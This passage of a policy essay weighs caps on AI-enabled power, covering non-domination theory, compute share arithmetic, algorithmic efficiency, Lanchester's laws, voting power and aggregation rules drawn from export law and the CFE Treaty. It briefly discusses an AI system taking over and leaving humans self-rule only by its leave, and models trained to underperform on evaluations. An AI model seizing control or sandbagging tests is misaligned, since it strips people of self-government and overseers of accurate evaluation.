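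If they are right, the case against a dominant actor depends on how reliably it behaves well and how long it must keep doing so. Even a small yearly risk adds up. An actor with a 1% chance each year of turning on the others would have about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years, and 63% within a century. Someone who cares only about probability therefore has ample reason to oppose potentially permanent dominance, unless the yearly risk is close to zero.

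The two views disagree when the risk really is close to zero, because Pettit thinks the power itself would still be objectionable. Simpson, who is sympathetic to Carter and Kramer, worries that the debate has become a deadlocked dispute over words, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it. The disagreement matters little for policy as long as nobody can prove that a dominant actor will stay benevolent for centuries.

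Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), doubts that domination is the best name for the complaint. As Pettit reports his view, people chiefly resent the subordination in slavery and caste, that is, ranking below another person. Subordination can come from having less power or status than others, even if they have no direct power over you. It also depends on attitudes, so a stronger party who neither uses nor welcomes the advantage may not subordinate anyone.

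Pettit takes this as a reason to prefer his own account. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being kind and regretting his power, and the law could stay as it was. The same would be true of a dominant state whose officials were modest about its strength. On Pettit's account, other states would still need protection that did not depend on the officials' modesty.

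### Does the argument support a number?

The principle of non-domination does not by itself set a percentage cap on an actor's share of power. Pettit accepts that a modern state will be far stronger than any of its citizens, but he wants arrangements that prevent it from keeping people from leaving, singling people out for hostile treatment, or imposing whatever general laws it likes. These arrangements include constitutional rights, independent courts, divided authority, elections and the freedom to protest. If the government decides to build a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to see the decision as bad luck under a fair system rather than the act of a hostile will.

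On the republican view, an actor with 60% of the world's compute might dominate nobody if others could reliably stop it from misusing its power, while one with 5% could dominate a neighbour that had no defence. Republican theorists want power to be accountable, and a cap is only one way to achieve that.

The size of the leader's share matters when the checks on it depend on the strength of whoever applies them. Suppose, as a simplification, that an actor's strength is proportional to its share. If the leader holds a share *s*, and the others can use a fraction *k* of their combined holdings in time, they outmatch the leader only if *k*(1 − *s*) > *s*, which means *s* < *k*/(1 + *k*). With perfect coordination, the leader must hold less than half. The limit drops to a third if the others can use only half of their strength, and to a fifth if they can use only a quarter. A 30% cap would be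 low enough only if they could use more than about 43%.

Coups by a few battalions show that real power is not strictly proportional. The calculation still explains why the right cap depends on how well the other actors cooperate, and why a higher cap might be safe if they cooperate better.

The case for a cap is strongest where other checks are likely to fail. Between states, no court can compel the strongest party to obey. Within a state, courts and legislatures could become unable to restrain the government if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who can now refuse unlawful orders. Accountability would then need to be backed by material resources the government does not control, as Harrington thought. If effective checks survive, the republican argument gives no reason to add a cap.

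### A dominant AI system

The dominant actor might be an AI system rather than a person or a state. Pettit treats any system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its own representation of them. He has individuals and organisations in mind, but a capable AI system would seem to qualify. Kolodny's complaint would not apply to an AI system, since he holds that only natural persons can rank above one another. He could object to people who ruled through an AI system, but his theory of what is wrong with being ruled has the awkward implication that an AI system ruling alone would subordinate nobody.

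Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes something close to a kind master in its essay *How to Make the Future Better*. An AI system that cared about humanity to some degree might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing sovereign society on Earth, while it controlled the resources beyond the solar system. Forethought offers this as one of the better outcomes if AI safety fails, and it surely is. But people would govern themselves only as long as the system let them, so on the republican view they would not be free.

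The system's training might change this verdict if it left the system unable to bring itself to attack people. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts a check inside an agent's own mind if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A system that merely preferred not to attack people would still dominate them, as a kind master does. Anyone who could retrain the system would also have power over everyone it could overpower, so the check would have to bind its developers too.

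Republicans also disagree about who must exercise control. According to Lovett and Pettit, some require control by the people affected, directly or indirectly, while others would accept well-designed legal constraints. An AI system held to fixed rules that nobody could alter might satisfy the second group but not the first, because people would have no say in the rules. Simpson remarks in passing that machines might one day protect people without having a will of their own, and so without dominating them. But a system able to protect everyone against every new threat would probably have to be an agent in Pettit's sense.

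### Excess wealth and uncorrected error

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends a limit on wealth, another source of power. "Having Too Much" (2017) sets out her limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. She puts the threshold at the point where more money no longer helps a person to flourish. She argues that very rich people can turn money into political influence through donations, lobbying and media ownership, which undermines democracy. She also argues that their surplus would do far more good if it met urgent needs. In her book *Limitarianism* (2024) she suggests a political limit of about 10 million pounds, dollars or euros per person in a country like the Netherlands.

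Her argument about democracy carries over to AI fairly well, because compute and loyal AI systems could also bring political influence. Her threshold does not carry over, because states and companies do not flourish as people do, so no amount can be set as enough for them to flourish. Political influence also depends on what others have: someone with 10 million has little advantage over rivals with 9 million each. The argument from urgent needs supports sharing the benefits of AI, but a dominant actor could share them generously without giving up any control.

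A consequentialist judges a distribution of power by its results. Forethought argues that if a single country or company developed superintelligence without extensive checks, the world would be much more likely to end up autocratic. Even a democracy could become autocratic if it no longer needed human labour. Forethought still sees some value in a lead that gives the leader time to slow down. It considers plans for such a lead most promising if power is spread within the leading country, a coalition of democracies shares the lead, or the whole world runs the project together. It says it has not vetted its suggestions deeply.

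Dispersed power can also guard against honest mistakes. Suppose any one actor deciding alone has a 10% chance of getting an important question wrong. If five such actors decide by majority and their errors are independent, at least three must be wrong for the group to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The benefit would be smaller if the actors relied on AI advisers trained on similar data, which might make the same mistakes.

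Having more actors increases the risk, however, when any one of them can harm all the others by mistake, such as by releasing an engineered virus. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is 41%. This risk is a large part of the case for a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A consequentialist would have to accept a dominant actor if that proved safer overall, but a republican would still object that everyone else was living by its permission.

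## What should the cap measure?

Harrington capped land because he believed whoever owned the land could feed an army. A cap on AI-enabled power needs an equivalent to land, and there are at least seven candidates: installed compute, compute used, tested model capability, energy, economic output, military force and decision authority. Decision authority means the share of consequential decisions that an actor or AI system makes without anyone else's consent. A good measure would track an actor's ability to dominate others, be checkable by outsiders, and be impossible for the actor to lower while keeping its power. None of the seven meets all three criteria.

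### The arithmetic of a share cap

The same formula applies whatever the cap counts. If the leader holds *L* and everyone else together holds *R*, a cap of *c* means that *L*/(*L* + *R*) ≤ *c*, or equivalently *L* ≤ *R* × *c*/(1 − *c*). A 30% cap therefore lets the leader hold at most 3/7, or about 43%, as much as everyone else combined.

Suppose the leader holds 75 units of compute and the others hold 25, which is roughly the split between American territory and the rest of the world. A 30% cap limits the leader to 3/7 of what the others hold, or 10.7 units, so it must switch off 64.3 units, about 86% of its compute. Cutting to 30 units would not be enough, because every unit it switches off also shrinks the total. If it hands units to the others instead, the total stays at 100 and it has to give up only 45 units, or 60%. If it keeps everything, the others must grow sevenfold, from 25 units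 to 175. At 2.5-fold growth a year, about the recent rate for chip sales, that would take just over two years, provided the leader built nothing in the meantime.

Because a leader can breach the cap when its rivals shrink, the rivals might build less or scrap chips to force it down. Under a 30% cap, if the rivals cut their holdings from 70 units to 60, a leader with 30 would have to give up 4.3. The rivals would lose more than the leader, but they could scrap their oldest chips. The leader would want its rivals' holdings to grow, since it may add one unit only when they add two and a third. It might pay for useful data centres in poorer countries, which would serve the purpose of the cap, or pay friendly governments to keep counting worthless chips in their holdings.

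### Compute owned and compute used

Installed compute is the easiest of the seven to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, and that only a few companies can make the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy them. But compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and the paper warns that a specialised military system might be dangerous even if it uses little compute.

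A cap on installed compute should measure computing power, not the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for such differences in speed, but the unit is based on peak speed. An actor could therefore lower its score by choosing chips with a modest peak speed and very fast memory, which can run trained models better than the score implies. It could also buy chips that fall just outside the legal definition of an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie accept that any such technical line will be imperfect and suggest that the parties monitor and renegotiate it.

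A cap on compute used would count the operations each actor performs over a period, no matter who owns the chips, so it would also cover companies that rent their hardware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The drafters would then have to decide which operations to attribute to which AI system. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, propose that a model's training total include every computation that could have changed the result, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total includes the large model's. The total excludes the computation behind any input that a human has significantly changed, and it also excludes trial models that people decide to discard. A developer could exploit the first exclusion by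 having people make superficial edits, and the second by training a hundred candidates and keeping one. A share cap could avoid both problems by counting all operations regardless of purpose, though it would then treat film recommendations and weapons research alike.

A cap on usage would not count idle hardware. An actor that owned half the world's chips but performed only a fifth of the world's operations could comply until it switched the rest on. A reserve of a million H100s, about 6% of the world's stock by Stanford HAI's count, could perform 10²⁷ operations in under 12 days at full speed. Keep the Future Human would allow no more operations than that for training any one model.

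Limits on individual training runs have further gaps. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that developers might learn to spread one run across many small clusters that are each legal. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can also run on a handful of them, and some models become more capable when they run for longer on each problem.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

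Researchers use "effective compute" to account for better algorithms. It is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the leader holds a share *s* of the world's compute and its methods are *k* times as efficient as everyone else's, its share of effective compute is *ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*). For example, a leader with 30% of the compute and methods twice as efficient has 46% of the effective compute.

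Nobody knows how fast efficiency improves. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year with model size and the amount of data held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates. One of them, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times.

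Several recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6 times a year, though its results range from 1 to 50. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025 and projects about 20 for the following year.

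The table applies the formula to an actor that has 30% of the world's compute and methods six months ahead of everyone else's.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 35% |
| 231-model estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 51% |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 58% |
| MIRI | 20× | 66% |

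The last row probably overstates the problem. MIRI measures how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached, which may improve faster than the frontier does. The estimates also count different things. Epoch AI thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms, and that the evidence is poor because developers seldom publish how much compute they used. Even so, a sixfold annual gain would be enough for a leader that complies with the cap to outweigh the rest of the world.

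A level cap has to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ within three years to keep out the same models. Barnett expects such limits to become unworkable eventually if progress continues, for instance if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. A share cap needs no such adjustment for improvements that everyone adopts, because they leave each actor's share unchanged.

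An actor with more chips may also gain more from the same published method. Earlier work estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main innovations and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they did not test might add another factor of up to 10. They attribute most of the remaining gain to methods that work better at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of its predecessor's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If the pattern holds at the frontier, a leader's share of compute understates its advantage. Epoch AI cautions that the finding extrapolates from small experiments across five orders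 of magnitude.

### Would a compute cap slow the search for better algorithms?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total operations its experiments used and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the 36 would have fit under a given cap.

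About half of the innovations would have been possible even under very strict caps, whether the limit was the compute that trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, or eight H100s. The transformer's inventors ran their experiments on a machine with eight older GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, but some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap on operations would have permitted it but an eight-chip cap would not.

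Barnett counted only published successes, and the failed experiments behind them may have used far more compute. If so, caps would be more restrictive than his figures suggest. But researchers short of compute would probably design experiments that use less of it. The number of operations behind a typical innovation also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on current trends the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s.

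All these numbers are tiny compared with what a share cap would allow. By Stanford HAI's count, 30% of the world's compute is about 5 million H100-equivalents. A leader that had to give up most of its chips could continue its algorithmic research almost as before, and better methods might make up for the lost hardware. In tests on small models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that innovations useful at any scale together multiplied effective compute by up to 3.5. If an actor with 30% of the world's chips kept a gain of that size secret, it would have 60% of the effective compute.

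### Tested capability

Capability tests would detect better algorithms, but capability has no natural total for an actor to hold a share of. Ho and colleagues place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model with capability *C* scores σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. The function σ is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* leaves the scores unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

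On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4, from 2023, has 1.60. If these were the only models, GPT-5 would seem to have 62% of all capability. But adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would fit the test results equally well, and GPT-5's share would drop to 52%. A rule against holding more than 30% of the world's AI capability would therefore have no definite meaning on this scale.

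A cap on how far the leader can get ahead would make more sense. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year and that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress. A treaty could forbid any actor from getting more than six months ahead.

An actor could evade a cap based on test scores by keeping its best model away from the testers or training it to underperform. Scores also depend on the instructions a model receives, the software around it and the compute it may use for each answer. A single overall score can also hide strength in one field. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images. A hidden lead in cyber attack would matter more than either. The list of tests can also be manipulated, since splitting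 one benchmark into two doubles its weight in the result.

### Energy and economic output

An advantage of capping energy use is that a large data centre's power supply is hard to conceal. However, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats training compute as proportional to the energy consumed multiplied by the efficiency with which the hardware uses it. If two actors each draw one gigawatt, but one has chips that perform twice as many operations per joule, that actor gets twice as much compute. An energy cap would therefore most restrict the actor with the least efficient chips, which is likely to be behind already, while the leader could comply by upgrading its chips. The leader might also build data centres next to steelworks or smelters and report the data centres' electricity use as part of those plants' consumption. Energy records are more useful as a check on other declarations.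 If a site reports 10,000 chips but draws enough power for 100,000, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

Economic output reflects better algorithms and skilled use of AI as well as hardware. But national output also includes much that has little to do with AI, such as haircuts and wheat, and statisticians have no agreed way to isolate the part that AI produces. Output also omits forms of power that aren't sold. An AI system that plans a coup adds nothing to GDP, and one that designs weapons may add little until the weapons are built. Multinational companies move profits between countries by adjusting the prices their subsidiaries charge one another, and they could do the same to stay under a cap.

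Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the benefits of AI may reach many people while decisions and profits stay with a few firms.

### Military force

Military force is the most direct measure of an actor's ability to coerce others. But it is hard to reduce to a count. Naval treaties that limited tonnage, for example, left out much of what made a fleet strong. AI adds another difficulty because the same machine may have both civilian and military uses. Aarne and Petrie see no easy way to ensure that a large fleet of civilian drones could not quickly become a military one. Even a monitoring chip inside a drone might be unable to detect whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

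A modest lead in force can also be decisive, as the English engineer Frederick Lanchester showed during the First World War. Suppose two forces of size *A* and *B* shoot at each other, and each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

Here α and β are the rates at which a single unit of *A* and of *B* destroys enemies. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that α*A*² − β*B*² stays constant throughout the battle. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the *square* of its numbers. If 30 units fight 20 of equal quality until one side is destroyed, the larger force wins with √(900 − 400), or about 22, units left, having lost only about a quarter of its units.

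This creates a problem for a 30% cap. Suppose the world has 100 drones, of which a leader has 30 and ten rivals have 7 each. If the rivals combine, they destroy the leader and have about 63 of their 70 drones left. If the leader can fight them one at a time, each victory reduces its squared strength, initially 900, by only 49. After defeating all ten, it still has √410, or about 20, drones. In general, a leader with a share *s* can defeat *n* equal rivals separately if *n* is greater than ((1 − *s*)/*s*)². At 30% that threshold is 5.4, so six or more equal rivals are safe only if they fight together.

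The square law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy, that nobody gets reinforcements or takes cover, and that both sides fight to the end. Analysts who have fitted Lanchester's equations to real battles, such as Kursk in 1943, have had mixed results. Lanchester proposed a linear law for hand-to-hand fighting, under which the same leader would be worn down by its fifth rival. Neither law holds for nuclear weapons, since a small arsenal can deter a much larger one. Drones that share targets over a wide area might fit the square law better than infantry did, but that is a guess.

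### Votes, vetoes and decisions

An actor's power can also differ from its share when nobody fights. Suppose several actors make decisions by majority vote, with votes in proportion to their compute. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power by imagining the voters joining a coalition one by one, in every possible order. A voter's index is the fraction of orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

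With holdings of 40, 30 and 30, any two actors have a majority and no one has a majority alone. Whoever arrives second is decisive, so each has an index of one third, and the largest gains nothing from its extra 10. If the holder of 40 instead faces six holders of 10 each, it is decisive when the coalition already has 20, 30, 40 or 50 votes, which means that it arrives third, fourth, fifth or sixth out of seven. Its index is therefore 4/7, or 57%, while each small holder has 1/14. As the others split into smaller and smaller holders, the index of a leader with a share *s* below one half approaches *s*/(1 − *s*), the same fraction as in the share-cap formula. For a leader at a 30% cap, the limit is 43%.

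The index treats every order as equally likely, but real coalitions are not random. If the two holders of 30 always vote together, the holder of 40 has no power. When every decision needs unanimity, each actor has a veto, so one with 1% of the compute has as much formal power as one with 40%. The supply chain for AI chips is similar because a few firms dominate the essential steps. A company that made a machine everyone needed could own almost no compute and still hold up everyone else's plans.

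Decision authority is meant to measure such control directly, and it comes closest to what republican theorists object to. Marciniak argues that a technology company in effect governs people when they depend on its service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no way to get those decisions reviewed. These conditions concern who needs whose permission, which cannot be determined from a company's share of chips.

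Decisions are hard to count. If an AI system approves ten million loans and a general orders one missile strike, the AI system has made nearly all the decisions, but the general's may be the most important. Someone would have to weight decisions by their consequences, and whoever set the weights would also have considerable power. An actor could also evade the cap by dividing a decision into many harmless-looking steps, or by having its AI system offer officials only the options the actor favours. The officials' approval may be a formality, since an official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Auditors could test for this by planting bad recommendations and seeing how many the official rejects.

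The cap would probably work better as a list than as a percentage. The list could name the decisions that no actor may make alone, such as launching an attack or changing the goals of a military AI system, and who else must agree to them.

### Should a cap combine several measures?

The main reason to combine measures is that they fail in different ways. A compute cap doesn't account for secret algorithms, which capability tests might reveal, and capability tests don't measure how many copies of a system an actor can run, which depends on compute. Neither would stop a state from using AI-run factories to build an enormous conventional army. Marciniak recommends looking at concentration across chips, cloud services, data, models and access to users together, because products that appear to compete may depend on the same supplier.

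Keep the Future Human already combines different ways of measuring individual AI systems. It proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more than one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a ban on any model above fixed limits on computation, however harmless it seems. The fixed limits would apply even if a developer persuaded the authorities that a dangerous system was safe.

Averaging the measures into one index would be a mistake. An actor with 80% of the world's military force and 20% on each of the six other measures would average under 29% and comply with a 30% cap. If each measure had its own 30% cap, the actor would breach the one on military force. But separate caps would create more disputes and false alarms. If each of seven measures had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, a compliant actor would have a 30% chance of failing at least one. Rivals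 could use every false alarm as a pretext, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement would have seven sets of technical arguments to choose from.

A long list of measures is also harder to verify and requires states to reveal more. Inspectors who test a military model or examine its chain of command learn far more than inspectors who count chips. A more workable design would set binding percentage caps only on compute and major categories of weapons, which are feasible to count. A large lead in capability tests or suspicious electricity use would trigger an inquiry but would not itself be a breach. A leader could still gain some power through better algorithms, so the parties would have to decide how large a lead they could tolerate before an inquiry led to consequences.

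## Who counts as one actor?

Suppose five firms each hold 15% of the world's AI compute, and all five answer to the same government. Under a 30% cap, each firm holds half the limit. If the cap treats the firms and their government as one actor, that actor holds 75%, two and a half times the limit. In reality, five American companies together owned nearly that much at the end of 2025.

Drafters could base an aggregation rule on legal ownership, effective control, jurisdiction, formal alliance or observed joint conduct, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the government appoints most of the directors at three of the five firms, and four of the firms have secretly agreed to refuse certain customers. An allied country has another 10% of the world's compute, and a rival country has the remaining 15%.

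| Aggregation rule | Holdings that count together | Largest actor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Those with the same owner | 15% |
| Effective control | Those whose use one party can dictate | 45% |
| Observed joint conduct | Those of parties that have acted together | 60% |
| Jurisdiction | Everything subject to one government's orders | 75% |
| Formal alliance | Everything subject to the orders of allied governments | 85% |

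### Ownership

US export law has a recent rule based on ownership. The Commerce Department's Entity List names parties to which American suppliers may not sell certain goods without a licence. A legally separate subsidiary used to escape the restrictions if it was not on the list itself. Some listed companies therefore set up affiliates to keep trading under other names, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's note *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

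In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by parties on the Entity List or certain other lists. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that these parties' stakes are added together, so a company is covered if two listed parties own 30% and 20% of it. The rule also covers indirect ownership. If a listed firm owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered too, although the listed firm's indirect stake in it is only a quarter.

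The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a listed party with 49% of the shares and the right to choose the board would not automatically bring a company under it. Owners may also conceal the size of their stakes. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the rule requires an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, to find out or apply for a licence. A register of compute could similarly treat a stake of unknown size as the largest it could be until the owner proves it is smaller.

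The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it in November 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports. On 9 November 2026 the department extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. It did not repeal or change the rule, which will return after that date unless the department acts again. The parties to a permanent cap could bargain away its aggregation rule in the same way without changing the percentage, so the aggregation rule would have to be as hard to amend as the percentage.

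A share cap also needs a rule for counting partial ownership. Suppose three investors each hold 15% of the world's compute directly, and each also owns a quarter of a firm that holds another 20%. If large stakes count in full, as they did under the FCC's spectrum cap, each investor has 35% and all three breach a 30% cap. If stakes count in proportion, each has 20% and all three comply. Counting in full makes sense if any one investor might be able to direct the firm. Counting in proportion assumes that influence follows the size of the stake, which is often untrue.

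### Control

EU competition law treats a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single economic unit if the parent exercises decisive influence over what the subsidiaries do in the market. If the parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the authorities presume it has that influence unless it proves otherwise. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a fine on the bank Goldman Sachs over a power-cable cartel involving a manufacturer that one of the bank's funds had owned. The presumption applied even for a period when the fund no longer owned all the shares, because it still held all the voting rights.

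The European Commission has also applied the idea to a government's companies. In 2016 it reviewed a joint venture between the French electricity company EDF and the state-owned company China General Nuclear. It concluded that the Chinese agency holding the central government's stakes could influence and coordinate the country's state-owned energy companies, so it counted their turnover together before approving the deal. By the same reasoning, the three firms in the example whose directors the government appoints would count as one actor with a 45% share.

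Control is harder to establish when companies rent their hardware. OpenAI decides what runs on the chips it uses, but the chips' owners, such as Microsoft and Oracle, could in principle cut off its access. One solution is to keep two registers, one for owners and one for users, and apply the cap to each. Each chip would appear once in each register, so the shares in each would still add up to 100%.

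A test of control covers more cases than a test of ownership, but it takes longer to apply. The Commission fined Goldman Sachs in 2014, almost seven years before the court's final ruling. An AI company could grow a great deal during a dispute that long. A cap based on control would therefore have to count the holdings together from the start and let the parties contest this afterwards.

### Jurisdiction

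A government can direct companies that it does not own or manage. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them ahead of other orders. A rule based on jurisdiction would count all five firms in the example under their government, because in an emergency the government might be able to use everything they have.

But the rule would treat a government that has to convince a court before it can direct firms the same as one that can simply give them orders. It could also encourage governments to take control of firms, because a government already held to account for all the compute on its territory gains nothing under the cap by leaving them independent. Drafters could avoid this by counting only part of the compute of firms that have strong legal protection from government orders, though they would have to judge how strong the protection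 was. A cap on states would also need a separate cap on firms, since a state well under its limit could still contain one company that controls all its compute.

### Alliances and the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, with caps for both alliances and single states. It put the members of NATO in one group and the members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in another. According to the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), each group could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Each group divided its allowance among its members. Once a group had allotted all of it, a member could raise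 its limit only if another member in the group lowered its own.

A further "sufficiency" rule was meant to stop any one state from having more than about a third of the weapons. The limit for tanks was 13,300 of the 40,000 allowed to the two groups together, or 33%, and the limit for combat aircraft was looser, at 5,150 of 13,600, or 38%. Because these were shares of the permitted total rather than of the weapons that existed, a state did not breach the limit when its neighbours disarmed, and rivals could not force it to make cuts by scrapping their own weapons. Compute grows too fast for a fixed total, but the parties to a cap could get a similar result by agreeing on a projected total for each year.

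The treaty also had to prevent a state from hiding weapons in another branch of its government. FAS's *Article III*, a commentary on the counting rules, points out that they cover all weapons of the five kinds in the area unless a specific exception applies, not just those held by what a state calls its conventional armed forces. Almost immediately, the Soviet Union transferred army divisions to its navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. After the other parties objected, it agreed in June 1991 to offset the equipment with cuts elsewhere.

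The definition of the groups was much harder to repair. *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay 1998) explains that negotiators could already see the Warsaw Pact breaking up, so they called the two sides "groups of States Parties" instead of alliances. But the treaty listed each group's members by name and had no provision for a state changing sides. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991, but the two groups remained in the treaty. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, Polish tanks still counted towards the same group ceiling as Russian ones, although Poland was now committed to defending NATO countries, including against Russia.

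Zellner and Dunay describe three options that the parties had considered before this enlargement:

- **Keep the two groups for the purposes of the treaty.** NATO's new members would have stayed in the eastern group on paper. NATO abandoned this option early, partly because Russia objected.
- **Redraw the groups to match the alliances.** Russia proposed to define a group as two or more states with a joint military command. Only NATO had one, so only NATO would have had a collective ceiling.
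- **Drop the groups and limit each state separately.** NATO preferred this, but Russia had reason to see it as one-sided because NATO's members would still fight together.

Under Russia's proposal, which it called a sufficiency rule for alliances, existing NATO members would have had to make room under the ceiling for each new one. Zellner and Dunay expected existing members to refuse cuts beyond a certain point, and thought the proposal was designed to limit NATO's collective defence and its ability to expand. The definition was worded neutrally but applied to only one alliance, so defining groups by a general criterion doesn't guarantee a fair rule.

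Russia gave up the demand in 1997. As Dunay and Zellner recount in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, it accepted NATO's plan for two kinds of ceiling. A national ceiling would limit the weapons a state owned, wherever they were stationed. A territorial ceiling would limit the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in a country, whoever owned them. An American tank in Poland would count towards the American national ceiling and the Polish territorial one. A compute cap could likewise count an American company's data centre in the Emirates towards both countries' ceilings, since both governments might be able to use it.

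The parties signed the adapted treaty in 1999, but it never came into force. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* explains that NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia met its commitments, including a promise to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. The original groups therefore stayed legally in place as more of the eastern group joined NATO. Russia suspended its participation in 2007. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) reports that one of Russia's six stated reasons was that former Warsaw Pact states had failed to adjust the treaty when they joined NATO.

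Russia repeated the complaint when it withdrew in 2023. In the Russian delegation's announcement, *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*, Gavrilov (2023) said that new NATO members had neither joined the treaty nor moved to the western group, and that NATO had therefore repeatedly exceeded or circumvented the group limits. He called the accession of Finland, which was not a party to the treaty, and the expected accession of Sweden "the last straw". NATO's members responded by suspending their own participation.

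The numbers support part of this complaint. The ceilings for one group add up to 78,800 weapons. In January 2007 the 22 NATO members that belonged to the treaty had combined limits of 101,697, which is 29% more. But they held only 61,281 weapons, below the total allowed for one group, while Russia held 23,266. Moving the new members to the western group would therefore have cut NATO's allowance by a large amount but perhaps removed few of its actual weapons. These totals could hide an excess in a single category or region, and they leave out the NATO members that were not parties to the treaty.

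The outdated groups were only one cause of the treaty's collapse. Hollis notes that some observers saw the 2007 suspension as a disguised response to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. By 2023, Russia had also invaded Ukraine. Even so, a permanent cap would have to last through many more changes of alliance than the CFE Treaty did. Its aggregation rule would need a procedure for reassigning a state that changes sides, and no single party should be able to block that procedure.

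### Joint conduct

Parties can also act as one without common ownership or a treaty. Under Britain's Takeover Code, an investor whose share purchases bring them to 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders. The code treats investors as one if they are "acting in concert", meaning they cooperate under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one, to gain or consolidate control of the company. The Takeover Panel, which applies the code, presumes that some parties, such as a parent company and its subsidiaries, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise. It does not normally presume this of shareholders who merely vote the same way on one resolution.

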